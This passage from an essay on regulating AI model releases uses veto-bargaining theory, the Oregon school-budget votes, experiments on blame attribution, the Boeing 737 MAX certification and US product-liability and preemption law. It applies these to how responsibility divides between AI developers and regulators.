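| 1 | 6 to 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 to 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 to 10 | 2 |

The regulator wants 7 in every row, and the rows differ only in how bad blocking the release would be for it. In the last row, the developer releases exactly what it would have released with no regulator.

If the regulator could also set conditions, it would ask for 7 and get it, provided the developer would lose at least 5 by shelving the model. If the developer would lose only 3, the regulator could get no more than 5. Whoever writes the terms has the advantage, and that advantage grows with how much the other side would lose without a deal.

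Nobody refuses a release in these examples. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), a review of the research that grew out of the 1978 paper, treats this as a general result. When both sides know what the other wants, vetoes should not happen, but the power to veto still changes the outcome. If an agency has never refused a release, a legislature can't tell from the number of refusals whether the agency moved safeguards from 2 to 6 or achieved nothing.

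Romer and Rosenthal also conclude that voters can be better off when officials may spend some money without asking them, because voters then lose less by rejecting a proposal to spend more. They admit this looks perverse. An AI regulator might likewise get stricter safeguards on a full launch if a small, low-risk release could go ahead regardless. If the hospitals that most need a model already have it, the regulator loses less by blocking the full launch.

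### When the developer has to guess

A developer rarely knows exactly what a regulator will accept. Suppose the developer thinks the regulator's floor, the weakest safeguards it would accept, is either 3 or 6, with equal odds. If the developer offers 6, the offer is sure to pass and the developer loses 4 points. If it offers 3, it loses only 1 point if the offer passes, but there is a 50% chance that the offer will fail.

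If the developer loses 10 from a refusal, offering 3 gives an expected loss of 5.5 (half of 1 plus half of 10), so it makes the safe offer of 6, which gives a loss of 4. If it loses only 5 from a refusal, the expected loss from offering 3 falls to 3, so it takes the risk. The two offers are equally good when a refusal means a loss of 7.

A company with a lot riding on a launch should therefore be more careful. Anthropic, for example, had confidentially filed to go public when Commerce blocked its models, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. A richer company with other products to sell can more easily risk a refusal. If the regulator does refuse, the public sees it blocking a model, although the developer could have avoided this by offering 6. The regulator may also be unsure how dangerous the model is, and Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) find in *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*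 that a proposer can gain further by choosing what evidence the other side sees.

### School budgets in Oregon

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing their model in Oregon, where districts could levy a certain amount without a vote and needed voters' approval for anything more. That amount depended on what the district had spent in 1916, so officials in the 1970s couldn't change it. Otherwise similar districts could face very different fallbacks for reasons unrelated to what their residents wanted.

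*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) studies 111 school districts that voted on budgets in 1971, and estimates that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Officials proposed budgets 14.3% higher in districts where the fallback budget was just below that figure than in districts where it was just above. Some districts that failed to pass a budget did close their schools for several months.

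Voters also misjudged what would happen if they voted no. State aid averaged $229 per student, but voters behaved almost as if it didn't exist. Many therefore feared school closures that the aid would have prevented. Officials gained from this mistake, and a developer would gain in the same way from a regulator that overestimated the harm of blocking a release.

A later change in the law gives better evidence that the fallback itself matters. From 1987 to 1990, an Oregon district that lost its vote could still spend at least as much as the year before. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening something worse.

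Not every proposer pushes this hard. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) found that, among 544 districts in New York State, large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted. Players in laboratory games also tend to offer more than they need to, and people sometimes reject a low offer even though they lose by it. Cameron and McCarty report both findings but warn that the usual laboratory game, in which two players split a sum of money, is only a rough match for a veto. These results suggest that the model is a better guide to a large company that bargains often than to a small one that cares what its neighbours think, but they don't show where any particular AI developer falls.

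### Threats and second offers

A regulator that can only block releases still has some influence over what a developer proposes. Unlike school voters, who can only mark a ballot, it can tell the developer in advance what it will refuse, and it can refuse one proposal in the hope of a better one later.

A regulator loses nothing by making a threat, so it is not obvious why a developer should believe one. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) works out when the developer should. Suppose the developer wants 2 and loses 8 points if the regulator refuses its offer. Half the time the regulator is relaxed, meaning it also wants 2 and would accept anything. Otherwise it wants 7, and the lowest offer it would accept is equally likely to be 3 or 6. If neither side says anything before the offer, the developer does best by offering 3, which the regulator refuses only a quarter of the time.

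Now suppose the regulator speaks before the developer makes an offer. A relaxed regulator says it is happy, because a threat would bring it more safeguards than it wants. A regulator that wants a safeguard level of 7 threatens to refuse. The developer then knows that the floor is as likely to be 6 as 3, and the risk of losing 8 makes 6 the better offer. The threat raises the safeguards from 3 to 6, even if the regulator was bluffing and would have accepted 3.

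A regulator's threat to block a release works only because some regulators would not make it. If everyone knew which outcome the regulator preferred, the developer would expect the same threat whatever minimum the regulator would accept, and would ignore it. An agency that threatens to refuse every release loses its influence in the same way.

American presidents seem to gain from threatening vetoes. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, examined 443 bills that Congress passed between 1945 and 1992. Presidents had threatened to veto 106 of them. Congress made some concessions on 63 of these, gave in completely on 10, and conceded nothing on 33. These counts probably understate how well threats worked. Presidents vetoed all 33 bills on which Congress conceded nothing, and the sample included every vetoed bill of any importance but only some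 of the signed ones. Presidents also signed 27 bills after getting only part of what they had demanded, which suggests that a threat can work without committing the president to a veto.

Cameron and McCarty report that if both sides know each other's preferences, letting the proposer try again changes nothing, because each refusal leads back to the same bargain. A second offer does matter when the developer is guessing. The earlier developer, which loses 5 from a refusal and thinks the regulator's floor is 3 or 6, offers 3 if it has only one chance. Suppose that after a refusal it has a one-in-three chance of trying again before the market moves on, and that it would then offer 6, having concluded that the regulator is strict. A regulator with a floor of 3 now has a reason to refuse 3 and wait. To get an immediate yes, the developer must open with 4, which is one more point of safeguards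 than it would offer with a single chance. At 4, the regulator can expect to lose 3 whether it accepts or waits for a second offer.

To look tougher and get a better bill later, a president may veto a bill that he prefers to existing law. The same tactic could suit an AI regulator that sees new models from the same few companies every few months. But people who would have benefited from a blocked model go without it in the meantime, and a regulator that blocks an acceptable release as a bargaining move is wrongly refusing it on purpose. It may have good reasons, but it ought to explain them to the legislature.

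In Oregon the second offers were often no better than the first. Voters rejected the first budget in 42 of the 111 districts. All 42 eventually passed one, four of them on the fourth attempt. Officials resubmitted 16 of the defeated budgets unchanged and slightly increased three others. Ladha and colleagues found no clear sign that officials learned from losing. They suggest that more supporters turned out for later votes and that some opponents changed their minds as closure approached. An agency has a better memory than an electorate, but it could also give in to the pressure of delay if customers grow impatient for a popular model.

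### What a refusal costs an AI regulator

In the June dispute over Fable 5, Commerce and Anthropic argued about how much was lost by keeping the model offline. Commerce's order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no easy way to sort users by nationality, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), so it shut off access for everyone. At a meeting the following Monday, Commerce was willing to restore Fable 5 to consumers if Anthropic fixed a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique only got the model to find flaws in software, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do that too, and people defending computer systems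 did it routinely.

If Anthropic was right, the block removed little danger and took away something useful. A rival's release weakens a regulator in this way when the rival has poor safeguards, because the danger stays on the market and a refusal removes only the blocked model's benefits. If the rival has good safeguards, a refusal does less harm because customers can switch to the rival's model.

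Anthropic also objected to recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Withdrawing a product people rely on is harder than blocking its release, so a developer that is allowed to launch before officials act can strengthen its position by launching quickly. The law can also add to officials' work. For example, renewing an emergency order every 90 days under the FRONTIER Act would take staff who are also needed for other work.

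Anthropic did make concessions. It built new classifiers, which are filters that detect and block harmful requests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that some routine coding tasks would go to an older model while the company refined the classifiers. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), listed further promises, including to work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick saying publicly that the approval would "strengthen America's leadership in AI". He seems to have thought a long block would hurt the United States, although officials have other reasons to say such things, and nobody outside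 the talks knows what Commerce would have accepted.

### More than one kind of safeguard

A scale from 0 to 10 is too simple to measure safeguards, because a developer can filter requests, check who its customers are, limit what the model may do by itself, or delay the launch. Anthropic sold the same underlying technology as Fable 5, for the general public, and as Mythos 5, with fewer restrictions for specialised users. Mythos 5 had weaker filters but a narrower set of users, so the two are hard to rank on one scale.

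Cameron and McCarty think that most results of the simpler models would still hold with several dimensions, as long as each side acts as a single person. They are less sure about models in which one side sends signals, such as threats. Neither side is a single person, though. Lutnick described the June review as partly an effort to align the whole US government, so several agencies presumably had views.

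More dimensions can help the developer. Suppose there are two scales, one for filters and one for customer checks. The regulator wants 7 on both and loses one point for each step below that on either scale. The developer wants 2 on both. It loses one point for each extra step of filtering but three for each extra step of customer checks, because they drive buyers away. If the regulator loses 8 points by refusing a release, it will reject 2 and 2, where it loses 10, so the developer must add two steps somewhere. It adds both to filters, losing 2 points instead of 6. The regulator is equally satisfied either way, but a criminal whom stricter customer checks would have caught gets through.

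### Who answers for the offer, and who for the floor

Suppose the developer offers safeguards of 3 on the single scale, the regulator approves, and a customer then does damage that safeguards of 5 would have prevented. The developer cannot excuse itself by pointing to the approval, because the regulator would have approved anything from 3 upwards, including 5, and the developer picked 3 because it suited the company.

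The regulator has to explain why it preferred a release at 3 to no release. It might say that a rival was already selling something worse. That could be a good reason, and some of the responsibility would then belong to whoever could have stopped the rival. If the regulator allowed the release because it lacked the staff to defend a refusal, the legislature that sets its budget also has to explain itself. But if the regulator overestimated what the public would lose without the release, it is responsible for that mistake.

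These explanations are hard to check because the forum needs to know the lowest offer the regulator would have accepted, and the regulator has good reason to keep that secret. In the earlier example, a developer that stood to lose 10 and didn't know whether the floor was 3 or 6 offered 6. If the regulator had published a floor of 3, the developer would have offered only 3. The regulator could avoid this problem by publishing a standard of 6 that the law forbids it to waive, but that would also block models it would rather have let through. The White House might argue that it keeps its review framework unpublished to protect its bargaining position, but Congress could still ask to see the framework in confidence, along with a record of what each developer first proposed and what officials finally accepted.

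## How blame divides between the one who proposes and the one who approves

When an approved release goes wrong, the developer and the regulator can each blame the other. Some scholars think having a second decision-maker still protects the public, because it restrains the proposer. Others think it mainly helps both parties avoid blame. Laboratory experiments and two air crashes support parts of each view.

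### The case for a second decision-maker and the case against

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Fama and Jensen asked why large companies survive even though their managers own little of the stock and so lose little of their own money on a bad decision. They divide a decision into four steps: initiation (making a proposal), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring (measuring and rewarding people's performance). Managers usually initiate and implement, while a board of directors ratifies and monitors. Fama and Jensen think this restrains managers because nobody controls a decision from start to finish. The owner of a small firm doesn't need this check because they pay for their own mistakes.

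In "Separation of Ownership and Control", Fama and Jensen describe the same division between those who propose decisions and those who approve them in professional partnerships, mutual insurers and nonprofits, and infer from its survival that it works. They limit the claim to private organisations that people join by contract. Still, their reasoning seems to apply strongly to an AI developer, whose shareholders collect the profits while people who never dealt with the company may suffer the harm.

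But besides approving or rejecting proposals, a board hires and fires managers, sets their pay and hears from their subordinates, and its outside directors damage their own careers if its controls fail. A regulator that can only block releases does none of this, and it may have no way to monitor a release after approving it.

Alexander Hamilton made the opposite case in *Federalist 70* (1788), arguing against making the US president share power with a council. He wrote that shared power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility" because each person blames the others and the public cannot tell who was really behind a bad measure. Hamilton thought public censure mattered more than legal punishment for elected officials, and censure requires the public to know whom to blame.

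Hamilton was much less worried about the Senate's power to confirm or reject the president's nominees. In *Federalist 77* he wrote that the president alone would be blamed for a bad nomination and the Senate alone for rejecting a good one. If the Senate confirmed a bad nominee, both would share the disgrace, "though in different degrees". Outsiders can tell the president's choice from the Senate's vote, whereas a council's members advise in private.

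The problem of many hands, which Bovens describes, comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who was writing about government officials. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone. He argued that people are responsible if their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

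In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others in turn, and nobody is responsible. A developer makes this argument when it says a rival would have released something worse. Thompson is also sceptical of officials who say they had no choice. US regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deeper, riskier water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety. A regulator that can only refuse has a slightly better excuse, since it cannot insist on anything directly.

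### When someone else makes the choice

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people can escape blame by handing over a decision. They ran seven versions of a game with 920 students in Zurich, 144 of them in the main version. Each group of four had 20 points to split, with a point worth about $2.40. One player, the decider, could split them fairly, with 5 points each, or unfairly, with 9 each for the decider and a second player and 1 each for two receivers. The decider could also let the second player choose. A receiver could then give up one point to take away up to seven from the others.

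| How the unfair split came about | Average points taken from the decider | Average points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The decider chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The decider delegated, and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The decider could only be fair or delegate, and the second player chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
| The decider left it to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

When deciders delegated, most of the punishment fell on whoever made the final choice, and deciders seem to have expected this. When receivers could not punish anyone, 17% of deciders delegated, compared with 56% when receivers could. Deciders who delegated also earned more on average than those who chose either split themselves.

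Unlike the second player, a regulator that can only block a release does not choose between a fair and an unfair version of it. The experiment better matches cases where a developer asks the regulator to decide what the safeguards should be.

People may be blamed even when they can choose only between bad options. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, let deciders pass the choice to someone who could pick only between two unfair splits. Receivers punished that person more, and the decider less, than when the decider chose directly. Garofalo and Rott, in *Shifting blame*, found that passing on only the announcement can backfire. Receivers punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more heavily when the spokesperson delivered the bad news and there was room for shifting blame.

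Bartling and Fischbacher also offer a way to calculate responsibility, in which each person's share depends on how much their action raised the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose a developer proposes a dangerous release a quarter of the time, and a lax regulator approves 80% of such proposals. Before anyone acts, the probability of a dangerous release is 20%. The proposal raises it by 60 points to 80%, and the approval raises it by another 20 points to 100%. The developer therefore carries 75% of the responsibility and the regulator 25%.

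If a strict regulator approves only 30% of dangerous proposals, the probability starts at 7.5%, rises to 30% with the proposal and reaches 100% with the approval, so the regulator's share is about 76%. This may describe how people react, since a strict regulator's mistake surprises them more. But it would be a bad rule for assigning blame, because a regulator could reduce its share by approving almost everything.

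### Blaming the proposer

Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, in *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* (2015), studied a situation closer to that of a developer and a regulator. In their first experiment, with 96 people, a group of five divided money between themselves and everyone else in the session. One member proposed a division, and all five voted on it, with some holding more votes than others. The recipients could not reject the result, but each had 30 points they could use to reduce the members' payoffs at no cost to themselves.

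When the group kept most of the money, in about 80% of their punishment decisions recipients focused on the proposer and ignored how many votes each member had. A member with 2% of the votes received about a fifth of the punishment when they had proposed the division, and almost none when someone else had.

In some rounds one member held 53% of the votes, so nothing could pass without that member's consent. Duch and colleagues found that having this veto did not increase the member's punishment beyond what they would expect for the largest member. That should not reassure a regulator much, because the member still received an estimated 85% of the punishment when someone else had made the proposal. The member's vote was also enough to pass a proposal, much as an agency's approval is enough to allow a release under prior approval.

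A second experiment, with 24 people, changed what happened if the group voted down an unfair proposal. In some rounds everyone then got an equal share, and in others nobody got anything. The threat of getting nothing gives a proposer more leverage, as in the Oregon school votes, but recipients did not punish proposers more for having it. Of the 30 points they could deduct, they took about 15 from the proposer in both cases, and nearly as many when the group rejected the proposal. If people judge AI releases the same way, they would blame a developer for proposing a dangerous release even if the regulator blocked it.

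The recipients might simply have been angry and looking for someone to blame. So Duch and colleagues asked 1,004 people in Britain to guess how groups had divided £30 between two charities. The respondents expected the division to be closer to what the proposer wanted, which suggests they thought proposers had more influence. They gave no extra weight to a veto.

One possible reason is that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions, and a veto-holder who lets something pass looks passive. If that is right, a regulator that can only object to releases might be blamed less for staying silent than it would be for approving a release under a system that required its approval.

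Caputo and Duch (2024), in *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution*, studied whether people blame a proposer for leaving out an option. In their experiment, which had 60 participants and 2,700 punishment decisions, one group member chose which two of three possible splits the group would vote on. Some proposers left out the equal split and then voted for the fairer of the remaining two. Recipients still deducted an average of 1.29 points from them, compared with 0.31 from other members who voted the same way. When the equal split was available, recipients gave proposers no extra punishment and punished members who voted against it.

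A developer that offers the regulator both a safer and a riskier version of a release could shift some of the blame to the regulator if it approves the riskier one. If the developer offers only one version to approve or block, it is harder to say that the regulator chose the weak safeguards.

### Blaming the last person to say yes

A regulator usually acts last, and its approval settles the matter. *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014; published as an article in 2015) tested whether settling the outcome attracts special blame. It put 144 students in groups where three people voted publicly, one after another, between an equal and an unequal split. On average, receivers took 2.12 points from the voter who settled the result in favour of the unequal split, 1.72 from others who had voted for it while the result was still open,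 and 0.86 from those who voted for it after the result was settled. About a fifth of the voters who would choose the unequal split when their vote was decisive voted strategically when they could leave the decision to a later voter.

The difference between 2.12 and 1.72 is small, and later results are mixed. A 2023 Hamburg thesis, *An Experimental Study on Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Decision-Making*, did not reproduce it and found that punishment depended on how unkind each choice was. Caputo and Duch did not find it either. In *Blame and praise* (2024), Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues ran votes among five people, with 180 participants in all. The decisive voter got extra blame when receivers could only punish, but not when they could also give rewards. Receivers differed a lot. Some hardly punished anyone, some targeted the decisive voter, and others punished everyone who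 had voted for the unfair split.

Bhatia and colleagues found no special blame for the first person to vote for the bad outcome. This does not contradict the results on proposers, because the experimenters set the options and the first voter only picked one.

### When voters cannot tell who decided

Powell and Whitten (1993), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Economic Voting*, compared 102 elections in 19 democracies. Roughly as Hamilton predicted, the economy affected support for the government more where one cohesive party was in charge than where coalitions, powerful committees or an opposition-controlled upper house divided power.

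Duch and colleagues got a different result when they hid who had proposed the division. Recipients who knew everything used 29.2 of their 30 punishment points, and those who knew neither the proposer nor the voting weights used 26.7, a difference that was not statistically reliable. But the recipients without clues distributed their points more or less at random. Voters who cannot tell which party is at fault may give up on judging the economy, while laboratory subjects who lose nothing by punishing can punish everyone. Both outcomes weaken a developer's reason to be careful, since its own conduct no longer determines how much blame it gets.

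These experiments can show whom people tend to blame when they know the rules and have just lost a few dollars, but not how much punishment a real regulator would face. In most of the games the approver also profits from the unfair split, while an honest regulator gets no share of a developer's sales. The players know exactly what each choice will do, but a regulator has to judge uncertain evidence. Regulators also have legal duties, and the people who judge them include courts, journalists and legislators with their own reasons for blaming someone.

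### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to switch with little new training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required training in a simulator.

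No airline could fly the 737 MAX until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. Since 2009, a Boeing unit that grew to about 1,500 people had checked compliance on the FAA's behalf, supervised by an FAA office of about forty. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to the unit, and by November 2016 the unit had 79 of 91. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the company was ratifying many of its own proposals. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents who did this work at Boeing reported undue pressure.

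Boeing also kept important facts from the agency. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS unexpectedly switched on in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS to work at low speeds and move the tail much further, based on a single sensor's reading. Its chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA group that decided on pilot training to leave MCAS out of the manual. The group agreed, believing that MCAS worked only in rare high-speed conditions. That November, Forkner noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a simulator and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. The group did not learn of the change before the plane entered service.

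According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff did know about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for training did not. The problem of many hands therefore existed inside the regulator as well as between the regulator and the company.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading made the plane's MCAS software repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight until it crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. China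 grounded the MAX the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

Boeing said the MAX had gone through the same FAA process as its earlier planes, and the FAA said it had followed its procedures. The two then faced very unequal consequences.

| Who | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Boeing | Agreed in January 2021 to pay over $2.5 billion: a $243.6 million criminal penalty, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for families. It paid another $200 million in 2022 to settle charges of misleading investors |
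| Boeing's directors | Settled a shareholder lawsuit for $237.5 million, which insurers paid |
| Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive | Lost his job in December 2019, left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits, and later paid $1 million to settle the investor charges |
| Kevin McAllister, head of commercial aircraft | Lost his job in October 2019 |
| Mark Forkner | Faced criminal fraud charges, the only individual to do so, and won acquittal from a jury in March 2022 |
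| FAA | Drew severe criticism from Congress, but no official faced criminal charges |

Boeing had the separation that Fama and Jensen recommend, with a board above its managers. But shareholders alleged in their lawsuit that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for monitoring it, and a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed.

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA's training group, a charge that treated the regulator as the victim. Prosecutors agreed to drop it if Boeing kept to the terms of a three-year agreement, but in 2024 they said Boeing had broken them. A judge rejected a later guilty plea, then dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, after Boeing accepted a new $1.1 billion settlement.

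Official investigators disagreed about the FAA's part. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was sound. That September, the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's secrecy and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". Congress then gave the FAA more control over the company employees who work on its behalf, but nobody at the FAA faced a personal consequence comparable to Muilenburg's dismissal, let alone Forkner's trial.

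### When approval adds someone who answers

The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX did not protect Boeing from blame for the crashes, partly because investigators could show what Boeing had hidden. Whether an approval helps a developer in a lawsuit is a separate legal question. The FAA had a better excuse because Boeing had misled it, but that does not excuse its decision to keep the plane flying after the first crash. By then, the FAA knew about MCAS, the flight-control software involved, and had its own estimate of the danger.

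Suppose the company from the earlier example proposes to release its code-writing model with a filter, and the agency publishes its reasons for accepting that filter. If a customer then uses the model to wreck a hospital's records, the company still has to answer for the filter, and the agency also has to answer for judging it good enough. But if the two sides agree on the filter in private, each can blame the other, as OpenAI and the officials could over the limited preview of GPT-5.6.

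The agency also has to be able to refuse a release, and to know enough to tell when it should. If it approves every model it receives, its approval mostly helps the company, which can advertise that the government checked the model.

Thompson would appoint overseers before anything goes wrong to find and fix weaknesses in how an organisation makes decisions. If they leave a known weakness alone and disaster follows, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed. He wants overseers to be both independent and well informed, but admits that this is difficult because people often learn about an organisation from friends inside it. The FAA relied for its knowledge on employees whom Boeing paid and promoted. The evaluators in the SAFE AI Act draft might gain similar knowledge as government employees, but they could still grow too close to the people they work beside, or hope for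 a job with the company later.

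## Whether approval protects a developer from being sued

In American law, a regulator's approval usually doesn't protect a company from liability. The FAA certified the 737 MAX, and Boeing still had to compensate the families of people who died in it. Courts treat approval as evidence that a company took care, but a jury may decide that a careful company would have done more than the rules required. When approval does protect a company, it is mainly through preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Most people injured by a product sue under state law, and if a federal approval preempts their claim, the court dismisses it without deciding whether the product was safe.

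Congress can write a preemption clause into a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) explains that courts can still find a conflict without one, either because a company cannot obey both federal and state law or because the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to do.

### Why a catheter maker won and a drug maker lost

In 1996 a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in one of Charles Riegel's arteries beyond the pressure its label allowed, and the catheter burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1.

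The 1976 law on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Medtronic's catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most thorough review, which takes about 1,200 hours per device. Once a device is approved, its maker needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that affects safety. A verdict that Medtronic should have built a different catheter would have added a state requirement to the federal ones.

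Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan and the drug entered an artery. The label warned of the danger but did not rule out the method of injection. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, and the US Supreme Court upheld her win 6–3 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Congress had written no preemption clause for prescription drugs, so Wyeth had to show that state law conflicted with federal law. It argued that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved. The Court rejected this argument because an FDA rule lets a drug maker strengthen a warning before getting approval for the change, and it said the maker "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times".

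Apart from the differences between the two statutes, it also matters whether the maker is free to change its product. Makers of generic drugs must copy the brand-name label, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court held that patients could not sue them under state law for inadequate warnings. If the pharmacist had given the same patients the brand-name drug, they could have sued its maker.

These rulings suggest how courts might treat an approved AI model, but the parallels are loose, and courts would look first to the wording of any AI statute.

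| Case | What the FDA had fixed | Could the patient sue? | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a pacemaker cleared in a review averaging 20 hours | Very little | Yes | A short government test before release |
| *Riegel* | Design, manufacture and label | Only if the maker broke the FDA's own requirements | An approval that specifies the model, its filters and its customers |
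| *Wyeth* | The label, but the maker could add warnings | Yes | An approval that lets the developer add safeguards freely |
| *Mensing* | The label, which had to match the brand's | Not over the warnings | A company that must run someone else's model unchanged |

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can tighten a filter in an afternoon. If the agency had only a veto and left the developer free to make such changes, the developer's position would resemble Wyeth's. Conditional approval moves it closer to Medtronic's, because the developer can say it had no power to change the details the agency fixed. A law that made developers seek permission for every modification, including safer ones, could accidentally give them this defence. Drug law avoids that for brand-name makers by letting them add a warning before the regulator approves it.

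### What the company told the agency

*Wyeth* let drug makers escape a claim only if they had "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the warning the patient wanted. Merck relied on this when more than 500 patients blamed its osteoporosis drug Fosamax for broken thigh bones, since the FDA had turned down a warning Merck proposed. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court said a company must prove that it fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning and that the agency told the company it would not approve one. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has proved this.

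So approval of the riskier version does not protect the company unless the agency is also on record as refusing the safer one. Suppose the company with the code-writing model asked to check customers' identities and the agency refused, perhaps on privacy grounds. The company would then have a good excuse if an anonymous customer did damage, but not if it had never asked.

A company may also have misled the agency. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Court held that injured patients could not sue a company for deceiving the FDA, because punishing such fraud is the agency's job. An approval based on false evidence can therefore keep blocking a patient's claim until the regulator discovers the fraud and acts.

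### Why the regulator seldom pays

Since 1946 the Federal Tort Claims Act has let people sue the United States for its employees' negligence. One exception bars suits over any "discretionary function", meaning a decision the law leaves to an official's judgement, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused".

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a 1973 fire in a Boeing 707 that killed most of the people on board. The airline blamed a lavatory waste bin that it said did not meet federal fire rules. The aviation agency had certified the plane without inspecting that part, because it checked only a sample of a manufacturer's work. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that choosing how much to check with a limited staff was the kind of policy decision the discretionary function exception protects from lawsuits. An AI regulator that approved a model after a brief look, because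 it had forty others to review, would have much the same defence.

The opening came four years later. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine in 1979, and it gave him polio that left him almost completely paralysed. His family said that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required, and had later released a batch that failed the safety standards. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) a unanimous Court let the case go ahead. Its test has two steps:

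1. Did the official have a choice? If a statute, regulation or policy prescribes a specific course of action, the exception does not apply.
2. If there was a choice, was it the kind that involves weighing public policy? Only those choices get protection.

*United States v. Gaubert* (1991) then made it harder to sue the government. When the rules give officials discretion, courts presume that they used it for policy reasons, and the injured person has to show otherwise.

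The wording of an AI bill therefore affects whether victims can ever sue the government. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act from July, the Secretary of Commerce "may" issue an emergency order, so a suit by somebody hurt by a model the Secretary didn't block would probably fail. If a licensing law barred the agency from approving a model before it received certain test results, and an official approved one without them, *Berkovitz* would help the victim. The exception for discretionary decisions also covers mistaken refusals. A developer can ask a court to lift a block, but a bank that went without the model has no realistic claim for its losses.

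### When nobody pays

Suppose Congress gave approval of the code-writing model the same force as premarket approval of a catheter, and a customer then used the model to wreck a hospital's records, at a cost of $40 million. The hospital could not sue the developer, because the approval would preempt the claim, or the agency, because approving the model was a discretionary decision. It could sue the customer, but the customer might be abroad or penniless, so the hospital would most likely bear the cost.

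Protection from lawsuits also changes what the developer does before an attack. Suppose that checking customers' identities would have cost $2 million and cut the chance of this attack by ten percentage points, reducing expected harm by $4 million. A developer that expected to pay for the damage would run the checks. Apart from its reputation, a protected developer would have no reason to run them, so it would wait until the agency required them.

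A veto-only regulator may be unable to insist on stronger safeguards. In the earlier bargaining example, the developer wanted safeguards of 2 on a scale of 10, partly because a disaster would hurt the company too. If approval protected it from lawsuits, it might want 0. A regulator that would lose 7 points by refusing a release would accept any level of safeguards, so it would get 0 instead of 2. The public would then have weaker safeguards than the developer would have chosen if it had no regulator and could still be sued.

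### The nuclear rule

In nuclear regulation, a licence does not transfer responsibility for safety away from the operator. Principle 1 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) puts the "prime responsibility for safety" on the person or organisation responsible for the facility or activity that creates the radiation risk. The government must set up an independent regulator, but the operator cannot hand over its own responsibility.

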